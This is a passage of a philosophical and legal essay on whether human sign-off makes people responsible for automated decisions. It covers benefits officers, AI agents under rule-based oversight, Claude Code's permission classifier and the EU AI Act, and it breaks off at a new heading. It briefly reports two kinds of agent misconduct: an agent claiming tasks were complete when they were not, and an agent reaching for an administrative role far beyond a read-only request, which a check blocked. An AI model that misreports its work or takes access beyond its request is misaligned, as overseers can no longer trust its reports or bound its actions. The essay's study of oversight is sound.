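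They also qualify the original claim that no causal link is necessary. Under their rule, a robot cannot run until someone has vouched for it, so the harm would not have happened if that person had not done so. She also knew that an autonomous machine might do something terrible, even if she could not know what.

These additions make it easier to accept that the signatory is responsible, but they do so by adding ordinary grounds for responsibility. Someone who switches on a machine she knows could be dangerous takes a risk. If the risk was unreasonable, she was reckless, and she would have been just as reckless without signing anything. So the signature could affect blame only where the risk was reasonable, and it is hard to see why she would deserve blame in that case.

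### Whether anyone can agree to deserve blame

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener had already posed this difficulty as a dilemma in 2022. He holds that a person is at fault if she does something harmful or wrong without justification or excuse, and that blame is a response to fault. If the signatory is not at fault, her declaration cannot make blame appropriate, just as announcing that you deserve hatred does not make you deserve it. If she is at fault, others can blame her whether or not she signed. Kiener thinks this holds on all the main theories of blame, on which it is a negative moral judgement, a feeling such as resentment, or a change in how people relate to someone. Without fault, there would be no way on any of these theories to distinguish blaming a person from being sad or disappointed about what happened. He argues that punishment also requires fault, since a criminal conviction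 condemns the offender.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that an indirect fault, accepted by consent, is enough, especially when no other kind is available. But the lack of a guilty person explains why people want someone to blame, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Taddeo and Blanchard object that the blank check makes people responsible in name only, and Champagne and Tonkens answer that social practices can change. A practice of punishing signatories could certainly take hold, as the medieval practice of punishing animals did. In 1386 the town of Falaise dressed a pig in a man's suit and hanged it for harming infants. Champagne and Tonkens use this case to argue against punishing robots. They think it would be odd to say that justice was done to the pig, however satisfied the crowd was. The same doubt applies to punishing a commander who has done nothing wrong.

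In their first paper, Champagne and Tonkens say that the blank check keeps the mechanism of scapegoating while "dropping its arbitrariness". Consent removes one injustice, since nobody is made a scapegoat against her will, but it is doubtful that this is enough. A company might, for example, pay a man a high salary to go to prison whenever its products kill someone. He knows the terms, could have taken other work, and has no say in how the company makes anything. The victims' families would probably feel cheated, because they wanted whoever was responsible to answer for the deaths, and the company has sent them an employee who agreed to stand in. The president differs from this man because she decides whether to deploy the robots. If she lost that power and kept the duty to sign, she would be in his position.

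Consent can make people liable, though, as it does with the father who guarantees the rent. Kiener also considers a more modest blank check, under which the signatory would bear a penalty without anyone claiming that she deserved blame. He notes that the law sometimes penalises people without proof of fault, but mostly for lesser offences that carry little stigma, whereas shooting surrendering soldiers is a war crime. Such laws also tend to place liability on whoever gains most from a dangerous activity, and a commander who uses robots to protect her soldiers isn't obviously that person. Signing in advance does a little to justify penalising her, because she chose to take the risk. But she chose once, when she took up her post, and could not foresee what the robots would do. Kiener adds that letting her accept or decline liability case by case would be fairer but would leave a gap whenever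 she declined.

That last point seems wrong if the rule also forbids deployment without a signature. When the commander declines, the robots stay in storage and there is no harm for anyone to be responsible for. So case-by-case liability is at least coherent, and it is close to sign-off. The worries about stigma and who benefits still apply, and they are good reasons to limit what a signatory can agree to bear, perhaps to compensation or the loss of her post.

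### Consent from someone of low rank

The blank check's signatory approves the deployment of a whole system and is senior enough to refuse it, whereas the benefits officer clears one proposal at a time from a system that somebody else chose. She is better placed than the president in one way, because she has a named family's file in front of her. But she can't send the system back for more testing, which is how the signature was supposed to prevent harm, and her job brings little prestige to compensate for the risk. The person at the council who most resembles Champagne and Tonkens's signatory is the chief executive who decided to use the system.

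The officer couldn't meet the liability either. In the earlier invented example, an officer who handles a thousand proposals a day approves four wrong ones. If each costs a family £1,500 (also an invented figure) in arrears and charges, that comes to £6,000 a day. A council can pay that, but a claim against the officer would be worth very little to the families.

It is also doubtful how freely she would be signing. Champagne and Tonkens want the signature to be both a fixed condition of the office and freely given. A president can meet both conditions fairly well, since she can decline to run, or run and never deploy a robot. But an officer who has worked at the council for ten years when the form arrives may have to choose between signing it and looking for another job. Financial pressure doesn't cancel consent altogether, since most people take jobs for the money and their contracts still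 bind them, but it matters whether she had a tolerable alternative to signing.

According to Champagne and Tonkens, someone who forces another person to sign is arguably responsible for what the machine does. Under this rule, a council that threatened its officers with dismissal would end up with the responsibility it was trying to pass on. In a later paper, they use the word "voluntold" for people whose superiors have volunteered them, but they accept that someone can take on such duties by taking a job that clearly includes them. An officer who applied for a post that was advertised with these terms and higher pay to match has agreed more meaningfully than the officer who found the form on her desk.

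Champagne and Tonkens also suggest that front-line soldiers could formally record whether they are willing to accept part of the responsibility, even after the general has signed. The council could copy this by having the chief executive sign for the decision to use the system and letting an officer who thinks the pace is unsafe record that she is approving claims under protest.

### Taking answerability instead

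Kiener also thinks people can take responsibility, but in his account they take on answerability. He describes taking responsibility as a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other by communicating the intention to do so. Consent and promising are familiar examples. A patient who agrees to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut, and someone who promises to help a friend move house then has a duty to turn up. In Kiener's view, people who make themselves answerable in this way owe the victim an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, concern for how the victim is doing, and steps to prevent it from happening again.

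Since none of this implies fault, the dilemma about blame doesn't arise. Kiener also thinks people can take answerability after the harm, when victims may want it most. (The 2023 paper by Champagne and Tonkens has "answerability" in its title too, but they still expect it to lead to blame and punishment if the robot does harm.)

Kiener's main argument borrows from David Owens's theory of promising. If a friend promises to help me move, I gain authority over him, because I can hold him to it or let him off. Owens thinks people have an interest in having such authority and in being able to give it to others, and that the power to promise exists because it serves these interests. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then insist on or waive. In a responsibility gap, nobody owes them one unless someone volunteers to. So if Owens is right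 about promising, there should also be a power to take on answerability. For those who reject Owens's theory, Kiener also argues that nobody could reasonably object to a principle that gave people this power, provided that the burden was only answerability and the volunteer had something to do with the harm.

That proviso limits who can take answerability for what a system does to people involved in developing or using it. Kiener measures involvement by proximity (how close someone was to the outcome in time or space) and relevance (how important her contribution was). The greater her proximity and relevance, the more her taking responsibility is worth to the victim. The proviso therefore excludes the celebrity in the Darfur example, who was not involved at all.

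Champagne and Tonkens have a better objection to waiting until after the harm, which is that nobody may come forward and a late volunteer does nothing to prevent the harm. Kiener admits that a purely optional power leaves a lot to chance. He therefore allows organisations to make taking on answerability a condition of certain roles, which he thinks is fair because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than taking blame or punishment. His later book, *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the normative power but centres on strict answerability, which does not depend on fault.

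A refund and a standard letter from the council would give the mother her money back. If someone had also made themselves answerable to her, she could insist on hearing how a stranger's wages got into her file, or decide that she would rather not go through it again. Kiener thinks this control matters because it gives victims an active part in what happens next, and because an explanation that someone owes them treats the harm as more than an insurance matter. She would also have a named person to write to instead of a switchboard. But she still wouldn't have anyone to resent, and if she wanted a culprit, a careful officer's apology might sound hollow to her, even though Kiener is probably right that an officer must have taken responsibility to apologise properly rather than just express regret.

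### Responsibility on the edge of one's control

The idea that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will predates the argument about AI. Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, distinguishes between being responsible for something and taking responsibility for it. People are responsible for their own actions whatever they say about them. Nobody alive today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, because it is too far from anything they did. Enoch focuses on cases between these two, such as the actions of one's young children or country, and the consequences of one's actions that one could not control. He calls this "penumbral agency", after the partial shadow around a full one. People are not initially responsible in these cases, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes they have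 a moral duty to do so.

One of Enoch's examples is a parent whose teenage son commits a crime through no fault of the parent's. The parent could truthfully say that the crime was the son's act and leave it there, but Enoch thinks something would be morally amiss in doing so. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the example works because the parent is already the obvious person to step forward, whereas an autonomous robot has no parent, so somebody has to volunteer before it is switched on. That is reasonable for a robot with no clear owner, but it has less force against the council, which chose its system and uses it every day. The officer is also easy to identify, because she approved this stop. The family's undeserved loss is a consequence of her action that she couldn't control, which is the sort of thing Enoch puts in the penumbra.

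Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to a special power. She imagines two truck drivers who have equally neglected to have their brakes checked. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of him, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame because they were equally negligent. But we would be appalled if the first driver said that thousands of people are just as careless and that the child's death had little to do with him. He would lack a virtue that Wolf says has no name, a readiness to take responsibility for more than one's share of the fault. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault, and an agency head with this virtue may offer to take the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused.

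Wolf's examples of luck include people in government offices who "sign off on things to which they ought to put a stop". On her view, the two officers who skim equally carelessly are equally to blame, but only the one who approved the mother's claim should ring the family.

Wolf also thinks the driver ought to feel terrible at first, but that his friends should try to console him and remind him how much of it was bad luck. Her view fits awkwardly with a mandatory signature. She compares the virtue to generosity, and an officer who offers to help the family because her contract requires it is doing her job rather than being generous. The mother may not care about the difference if she gets the help. But on Wolf's view she can only expect a decent person to offer it, whereas on Kiener's she can demand it once the officer has taken answerability. Enoch is closer to Kiener here because he also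 describes a normative power, though he adds that the officer may have had a duty to use it.

### The officer's signature

Clicking "approve" doesn't obviously make the careful officer answerable in Kiener's sense. He says people can take responsibility informally, for example by apologising, but they have to communicate it somehow, and by clicking she communicates only that the payments may stop. She owes the mother an account of her decision anyway, because she made it. If the council wants her signature to create any further obligation, it has to tell her what she is accepting. It could say, for instance, that an officer who approves a stop that turns out to be wrong will find out what happened, explain it to the family and see that the payments start again.

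She could take on those duties before the approval or after the mistake came to light, and in neither case would she be to blame for the records error. But she can carry them out only if the council lets her. If she can't see where the wages came from, she can tell the mother only that they were in the file, which the mother already knows. In Kiener's terms, the officer has proximity, while the manager who chose to rely on those records may have more relevance. The mother would learn more if the manager had signed too.

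The signature could also make the officer liable to a limited sanction, such as a formal warning, if she had agreed to it freely. But it couldn't give her knowledge she lacked when she approved the claim, or a power to refuse that the council had withheld. The council would also remain responsible, because the mother never agreed to hold the officer responsible in its place.

A signature can lead to blame indirectly, depending on what the form says. Signing "I accept full responsibility for this decision" does not put a careful officer at fault. "I have confirmed these wages with the employer" is a statement of fact, of the sort the law sometimes requires professionals to certify. An officer who signs it without ringing the employer has lied, and the mother can blame her for that. If the officer instead promised to ring before each approval, breaking that promise without a good reason would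 also be a fault. Officers can honestly sign either wording only if they have time to make the call. At 30 seconds a claim they don't, so a council that demanded the statement at that pace would be asking them to lie.

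## Approving each step or setting rules beforehand

If the council gave its officers time to ring every employer, it would lose most of the time it bought the system to save. Any organisation that adds sign-off to an automated process must choose between full review, which defeats the purpose of automating, and light review, which is review in name only. Writers on the responsibility gap have known about this dilemma since 2004, and it has become harder to avoid as machines have taken on longer tasks.

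### From the biopsy to the inbox

In a footnote, Matthias calls sign-off the "trivial solution" and rejects it. His example is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common, and a false alarm can cause a healthy person considerable expense and distress. A pathologist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the designers built the machine for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Matthias says that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine.

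He is right about a clinic that can't reach an expert, but checking a job often takes much less time than doing it. In the earlier invented example, an officer who skimmed 1,000 proposals and investigated only the suspicious ones needed about 27 hours instead of nine weeks. Similarly, because the clinic's machine seldom misses a cancer, a pathologist in a distant city could check only the slides it marks as positive, before anyone starts treatment.

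Sparrow takes approval more seriously. When he contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which planned to rely heavily on robots, the manager quickly insisted that a human would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow thinks this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it can last. Combat is getting faster, especially in the air, and he expects that survival will often depend on deciding faster than a human can. An enemy can also attack the communications between a weapon and its supervisor, which might disable every robot that has to wait for permission. Once one country has weapons that don't need permission, every other country has a strong incentive to build them too.

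These are predictions about what armies will do. They give no reason to doubt that an approver with enough time and a working radio is responsible for what she approves. They apply only partly outside war. The benefits officer doesn't face jamming and can usually wait a few days to decide about a family's rent. But competition applies there too, because a software company whose programmers approve every step may finish later than a rival whose programmers don't.

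Baum and colleagues restate the dilemma for AI agents. Their example is a "secretary agent" that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant ones, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves every item, she is back to dealing with her own correspondence one decision at a time. If she only glances at overall patterns occasionally, her review is too coarse to protect what she cares about.

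In their example, approving each step might not be enough even if the group leader had time to do it, a difficulty that Matthias and Sparrow did not consider. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, and the group leader regards supervising students as central to her job. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each have a plausible reason to see it, and confidential work soon circulates widely. A careful approver could have agreed to each of these actions. The council has the same problem if its system examines one housing estate more closely than another.

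### How programmers answer permission requests

Programmers who use AI agents have faced this dilemma for some time. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. When Anthropic launched a way to avoid constant permission requests, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent still asked by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

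Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

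An AI classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run for hours. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own work was at risk, and a programmer protecting her company's database might be more careful. But she would have to do more than six times as well as they did to match the automatic check. Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

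Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 it made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

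Anthropic's check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent shows them before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action. They are evidently reading the plans, perhaps because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change. But they may reject a plan because they would have done the job another way, and the published figures don't show whether they would notice a dangerous one.

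These results are awkward for anyone who wants sign-off mainly so that somebody is responsible. With manual approval, a person approved every command but often had hardly read it. Fewer dangerous commands get through with automatic approval, but nobody has approved the ones that do, and a user who keeps the default has decided little. A defender of sign-off has to explain why an unread approval is worth the extra danger, or find another point at which someone becomes responsible.

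### A rule that Amazon denies making

News reports in March 2026 suggested that Amazon was moving in the opposite direction. Its shopping website had had four serious failures in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported on an email about the failures from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. According to Fortune's (2026) account of that report, Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

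Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it has since fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

Internal documents complicate this account, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) sets them against the company's denial. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting at which managers discussed the failures. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon seems to have planned some extra scrutiny, but these reports don't establish that the sign-off rule ever took effect, so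 the rule is a poor precedent.

After a separate incident in its cloud-computing business, Amazon did say it had added mandatory peer review for "production access", meaning access to live systems. This rule is narrower than the reported one. It applies where a mistake could reach customers, whether or not an engineer used AI to make the change.

Amazon's own account of the shopping-site incident also shows the limits of having a person decide whether to act on an AI tool's advice. The tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and a human engineer followed it. A senior colleague's approval would have helped only if the colleague had known or found out that the wiki was outdated.

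### Control without an approver

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of control that does not depend on approval. On their account, which Baum and colleagues adopt, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that the behaviour would change if those reasons did. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

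Having an approver doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. The council's reason for stopping a benefit is that the claimant earns too much. But an officer with 30 seconds and only the file is likely to stop the mother's payments whatever she really earns, so the decision doesn't track that reason. Tracing also fails if the officer doesn't understand how the system matches records and no superior has taken charge of the matter.

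Control doesn't require an approver either. Suppose the employer must confirm the wages before the system stops a payment, and no officer approves individual cases. A manager has studied the system's mistakes, follows the appeals and knows that she is responsible for how it works. Payments then depend on what people actually earn, and the manager understands the system well enough to answer for it. An officer who rang every employer would also make payments depend on actual earnings, so approval can be one way to achieve control.

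Matthias could object that the manager still has no control over an individual case in which a payroll clerk gives the wrong answer. Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole system, and a system can meet it even when one family loses its benefit by mistake. Baum and colleagues say the task is better described as closing a "control gap" than as finding someone to blame. Closing that gap means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. That is a sensible aim, but it leaves Matthias's question unanswered.

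Tracking also depends on which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly without following its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent bases each refusal on a proximal reason, such as a full diary, but the refusals taken together don't reflect the group leader's commitment to her students. If she were asked to approve refusals one at a time, she too would be led to focus on the proximal reasons.

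Herman Veluwenkamp raises the further difficulty that some reasons apply to everyone. A system that follows such reasons isn't necessarily following any particular person's reasons, so we can't use tracking to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. Everyone may have some reason to want students to do well, but the group leader has a special duty to these students because she supervises them.

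### The group leader's rules

Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise oversight mainly before and after an agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person who puts the agent to work, whom they call the principal, writes down the terms on which it may act and revises them in the light of what it does. For the group leader, this would go roughly as follows:

1. She sets the rules. They state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no specific rule settles a case, and when it must refer something back to her. Some of the content comes with her job, such as the university's confidentiality policy.
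2. The agent deals with the week's correspondence. Its training, limits built into its software and barriers outside it are supposed to keep it within the rules. It asks her only about the cases she told it to refer.
3. She inspects the records and sees that most of the refusals went to students. She had never written that students should take priority, because she hadn't noticed that she was relying on it.
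4. She revises the rules. She might reserve some time for students and require the agent to ask before it sends an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the group. The cycle then begins again.

A human secretary might never need such detailed instructions. She would learn from colleagues and conversation that students matter to her boss, and could explain why if someone asked. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent has no reliable equivalent, so the principal has to make her expectations explicit.

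Users of Claude Code can already list actions that the automatic check must never allow, whatever anyone asks for later. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. But preventing a plainly excessive action is easier than getting an agent to give a professor's students the right amount of her time.

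Inspecting the records can bring the dilemma back. If the agent handles 40 items an hour for a 40-hour week (invented figures), it produces 1,600 records, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take more than 13 hours. The group leader saves time only if she can read them in a condensed form, such as a one-page list of everyone the agent turned away, grouped into students, journalists and colleagues. Baum and colleagues likewise say that a system that produces a million justifications no human can read has failed, even if every justification is correct.

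Inspection also comes too late for some harms. A student who missed an appointment can have one the following week, but nobody can recall a leaked manuscript. Approval beforehand is therefore most useful for actions that are hard to undo, while rules and later inspection can cover the rest. Anthropic recommends a similar division, letting routine commands run and advising people to look at high-stakes changes themselves.

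Agents may not reliably follow such rules. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents that identified eleven types of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't, so a principal who relied on an agent's own reports could be misled. The paper requires that people be able to express the rules as reasons, check the agent's conduct against them, and reliably change that conduct by revising them. It suggests that current systems don't meet these requirements in any demanding sense. The paper concludes that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, organisations should postpone using those agents until the requirements can be met. The proposal therefore doesn't yet give a council a way to replace its officers with a set of rules.

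### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Suppose the group leader wrote sensible rules and read the records, but the agent exposed a confidential draft through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. Baum and colleagues defend a strict answerability, named by analogy with strict offences in law, under which she must still answer for the leak. This duty comes with her role, whereas under Kiener's earlier proposal she would have to take it on by a declaration.

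The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. They have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable.

Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader couldn't have foreseen this leak or responded to the danger of the exchange when it happened, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking a colleague's work, so she had the opportunity that Shoemaker requires.

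The reply depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The group leader had a chance to guard against leaks in general, but perhaps not against leaks of this kind. If the description is broad enough, almost anyone connected with the agent could have done something earlier. Baum and colleagues limit this by asking whose role it was to guard against the harm. That seems right for a group leader who handles her colleagues' drafts, but the argument is only as clear as the role, and many people who use AI agents have no agreed list of what they are supposed to prevent.

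The colleague whose draft leaked can demand an explanation, even if the group leader cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. She might justify her conduct, offer an excuse, show that the agent didn't cause the leak, or argue that preventing it was never part of her role. If none of these is available, she can at least acknowledge what happened and apologise. Whether anyone may also blame her depends on what went wrong:

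- If the rules and her inspections were reasonable, she explains what she did and nobody blames her.
- If she was negligent, she has no good answer and is open to blame. She might have forgotten to write any rule about confidential drafts, or never have opened the records.
- If the rules clearly forbade the action and the system failed to follow them, the company that provided the agent must answer, because making it follow its rules was the company's job. The software may have been unable to represent the rule properly, or it may have represented the rule and not enforced it.

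The group leader and the company may both be answerable for the same leak. Baum and colleagues deny that more responsibility for one person means less for the others. Each owes the colleague a full answer, so the practical problem is whom she should ask first. Their view seems right for explanations, because the group leader can explain her rules without reducing what the company has to explain about its software. Compensation is different, since the colleague shouldn't recover the same loss twice, and the paper leaves the question of compensation open.

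The paper claims that strictness closes the responsibility gap, but later limits this to accountability. The limit matters most when everyone has acted reasonably, because the colleague can then question someone but can't blame anyone. The culpability gap that Matthias described therefore remains.

### Unread records and unlucky rules

A group leader could write good rules, file an inspection report every week and read none of the records. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their proposal could encourage it, because documents make control look real whether or not anyone exercises it. They reply that genuine rules include reasons, that genuine inspection involves examining patterns, and that the principal is answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork. They claim only that these features make pretence easier to spot.

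Someone still has to be able to identify it. A student who asked for a meeting sees one polite refusal and doesn't know how many others received the same message. The group leader is best placed to notice the pattern, but she isn't reading the records. Baum and colleagues recognise that affected people need an accepted right to challenge what an agent does and the resources to use that right, and that their proposal provides neither. The university could also test the group leader's inspections by planting a few improper refusals in the records and seeing whether she mentions them on Friday, much as a council could plant errors in an officer's queue.

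Luck is harder to deal with. Suppose two group leaders set identical rules that don't cover a certain unusual exchange. The exchange occurs in only one group, and a draft leaks. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. A principal depends less on whether the agent happens to act well on a given day, but she does depend on whether her rules happen to cover the cases that arise. If they miss one, people might treat her bad luck as a fault and call the rules inadequate for that reason alone.

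Baum and colleagues think strict answerability prevents this. She has to explain herself whether or not she was at fault, so nobody needs to invent a fault to get an explanation. That works if the people who hear her explanation judge the rules by what she could have known when she wrote them. After a leak, though, the missing rule will look obvious, and the people who lost something will probably judge her less generously. A dated note of what she considered, and why, would give her some protection. Nobody will ask the other group leader to explain anything, so that leader is in much the same position as Wolf's careless driver who got home safely.

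Under this method, the council would decide in advance which proposals an officer must examine. One rule might refer any claim in which the employer is more than 50 miles from the claimant's home. If the stranger's wages came from a town 200 miles away, the mother's claim would go to an officer, who would have 20 minutes to investigate it. Whoever wrote the rule would be accountable for the claims that never reached an officer.

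It isn't clear who that would be. Baum and colleagues confine their account to a single person who oversees one or more agents, and say it needs further work to cover several people sharing oversight or a principal that is itself an institution. A council is an institution, and its managers, officers and contractors would all have some part in the rules. For the account to apply, the council would have to put one person in charge who had the authority to change the rules and the time to read the records. HMRC's child benefit scheme had no such person when staff moved the payroll check to the end.

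## What the law attaches to an approval

A legislature could order the council to put one competent person in charge of its system. European law partly requires this, and courts and professional bodies have dealt with approvals by lawyers, engineers and commanders for much longer. Their rules differ in what they require of the approver, whom they penalise when an approval goes wrong, and whether that person must have been at fault.

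### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives or loses welfare benefits. The current oversight rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

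The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the companion rule for deployers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

Under these rules, an overseer must be able to override a decision, but nobody has to approve it before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person missed four in ten false matches (an invented rate) and their errors were independent, both would miss the same one only 16 times in 100. But two people who look at the same photographs, knowing that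 the system has flagged a match, will tend to make the same mistakes. The requirement also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and in these settings a false match could lead to someone being detained.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to benefits systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

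From then on, a provider or deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The oversight rules put no duty on the overseer. An officer who approves everything without reading it may be breaching her employment contract, but only the council could have broken the Act, by giving her too little training or support.

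Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and it depends partly on workload and working conditions. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but it can't give an officer 20 minutes for each claim. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the deployer's duty to supply competence, training and support as covering automation bias too. They call this reading plausible, and no court has yet confirmed it. They also think a provider must do more than display a warning, since the Act requires oversight to be effective.

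Even on their reading, a breach would be hard to prove. Careful officers make mistakes too, so one wrong approval doesn't establish bias. Psychologists usually need many decisions to detect it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records, including the time stamps. A log showing an approval every 30 seconds would be good evidence against the council, but much weaker evidence about how this officer handled this claim.

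Sometimes it is also unclear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, the provider of a hiring tool counts its results as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80 per cent of the highest rate for any group. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have deferred to the tool, or she may have decided that a difference of one candidate is not evidence of unfairness.

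Planned human review can even exempt a system from the oversight rules. A provider may classify its system as not high-risk on several grounds, one of which covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider makes this judgement itself, and that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them. The council's provider probably couldn't use this exemption, because it does not cover systems that profile individuals.

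### When a human step is too thin to count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Sign-off seems like an easy way to avoid the article, since a decision that an officer approves with a click is arguably no longer solely automated.

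EU guidelines from 2018 are meant to prevent this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes their requirement that oversight be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds that the reviewer needs training, freedom from pressure, information about how the organisation collected the data, and enough time. Its example is someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. An officer with 30 seconds and no way of seeing where the wages came from would probably not meet the requirements for time and information.

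The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). It is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

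The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. Dividing the work between the two companies could then have left her without an explanation. The court avoided this by treating the agency, which could explain the score, as a decision-maker.

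Chiodo and colleagues base their example of a lender who adds nothing to a credit score on this case, and they say that the lender considered no other relevant data. The court did not find this. It relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, which is easier to establish than what a loan officer was thinking. But it is a crude measure, because an officer who carefully reviewed a system that was wrong once in a thousand times would also agree with it in almost all cases.

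The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain how it applies within a single council. Laux and Ruschemeier think that a decision can count as automated if the machine's output was decisive, even if the person who makes the decision has real power to decide otherwise. A council could then satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22. The council could face a fine and compensation claims, while the officer would normally face neither.

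If legislation authorises the council to stop benefits automatically, the mother has a right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. These rights may help her more than an approval beforehand, because the person who reviews her complaint will have her payslips as well as the council's file. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states dropped the idea, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. Britain has rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

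### A lawyer's signature

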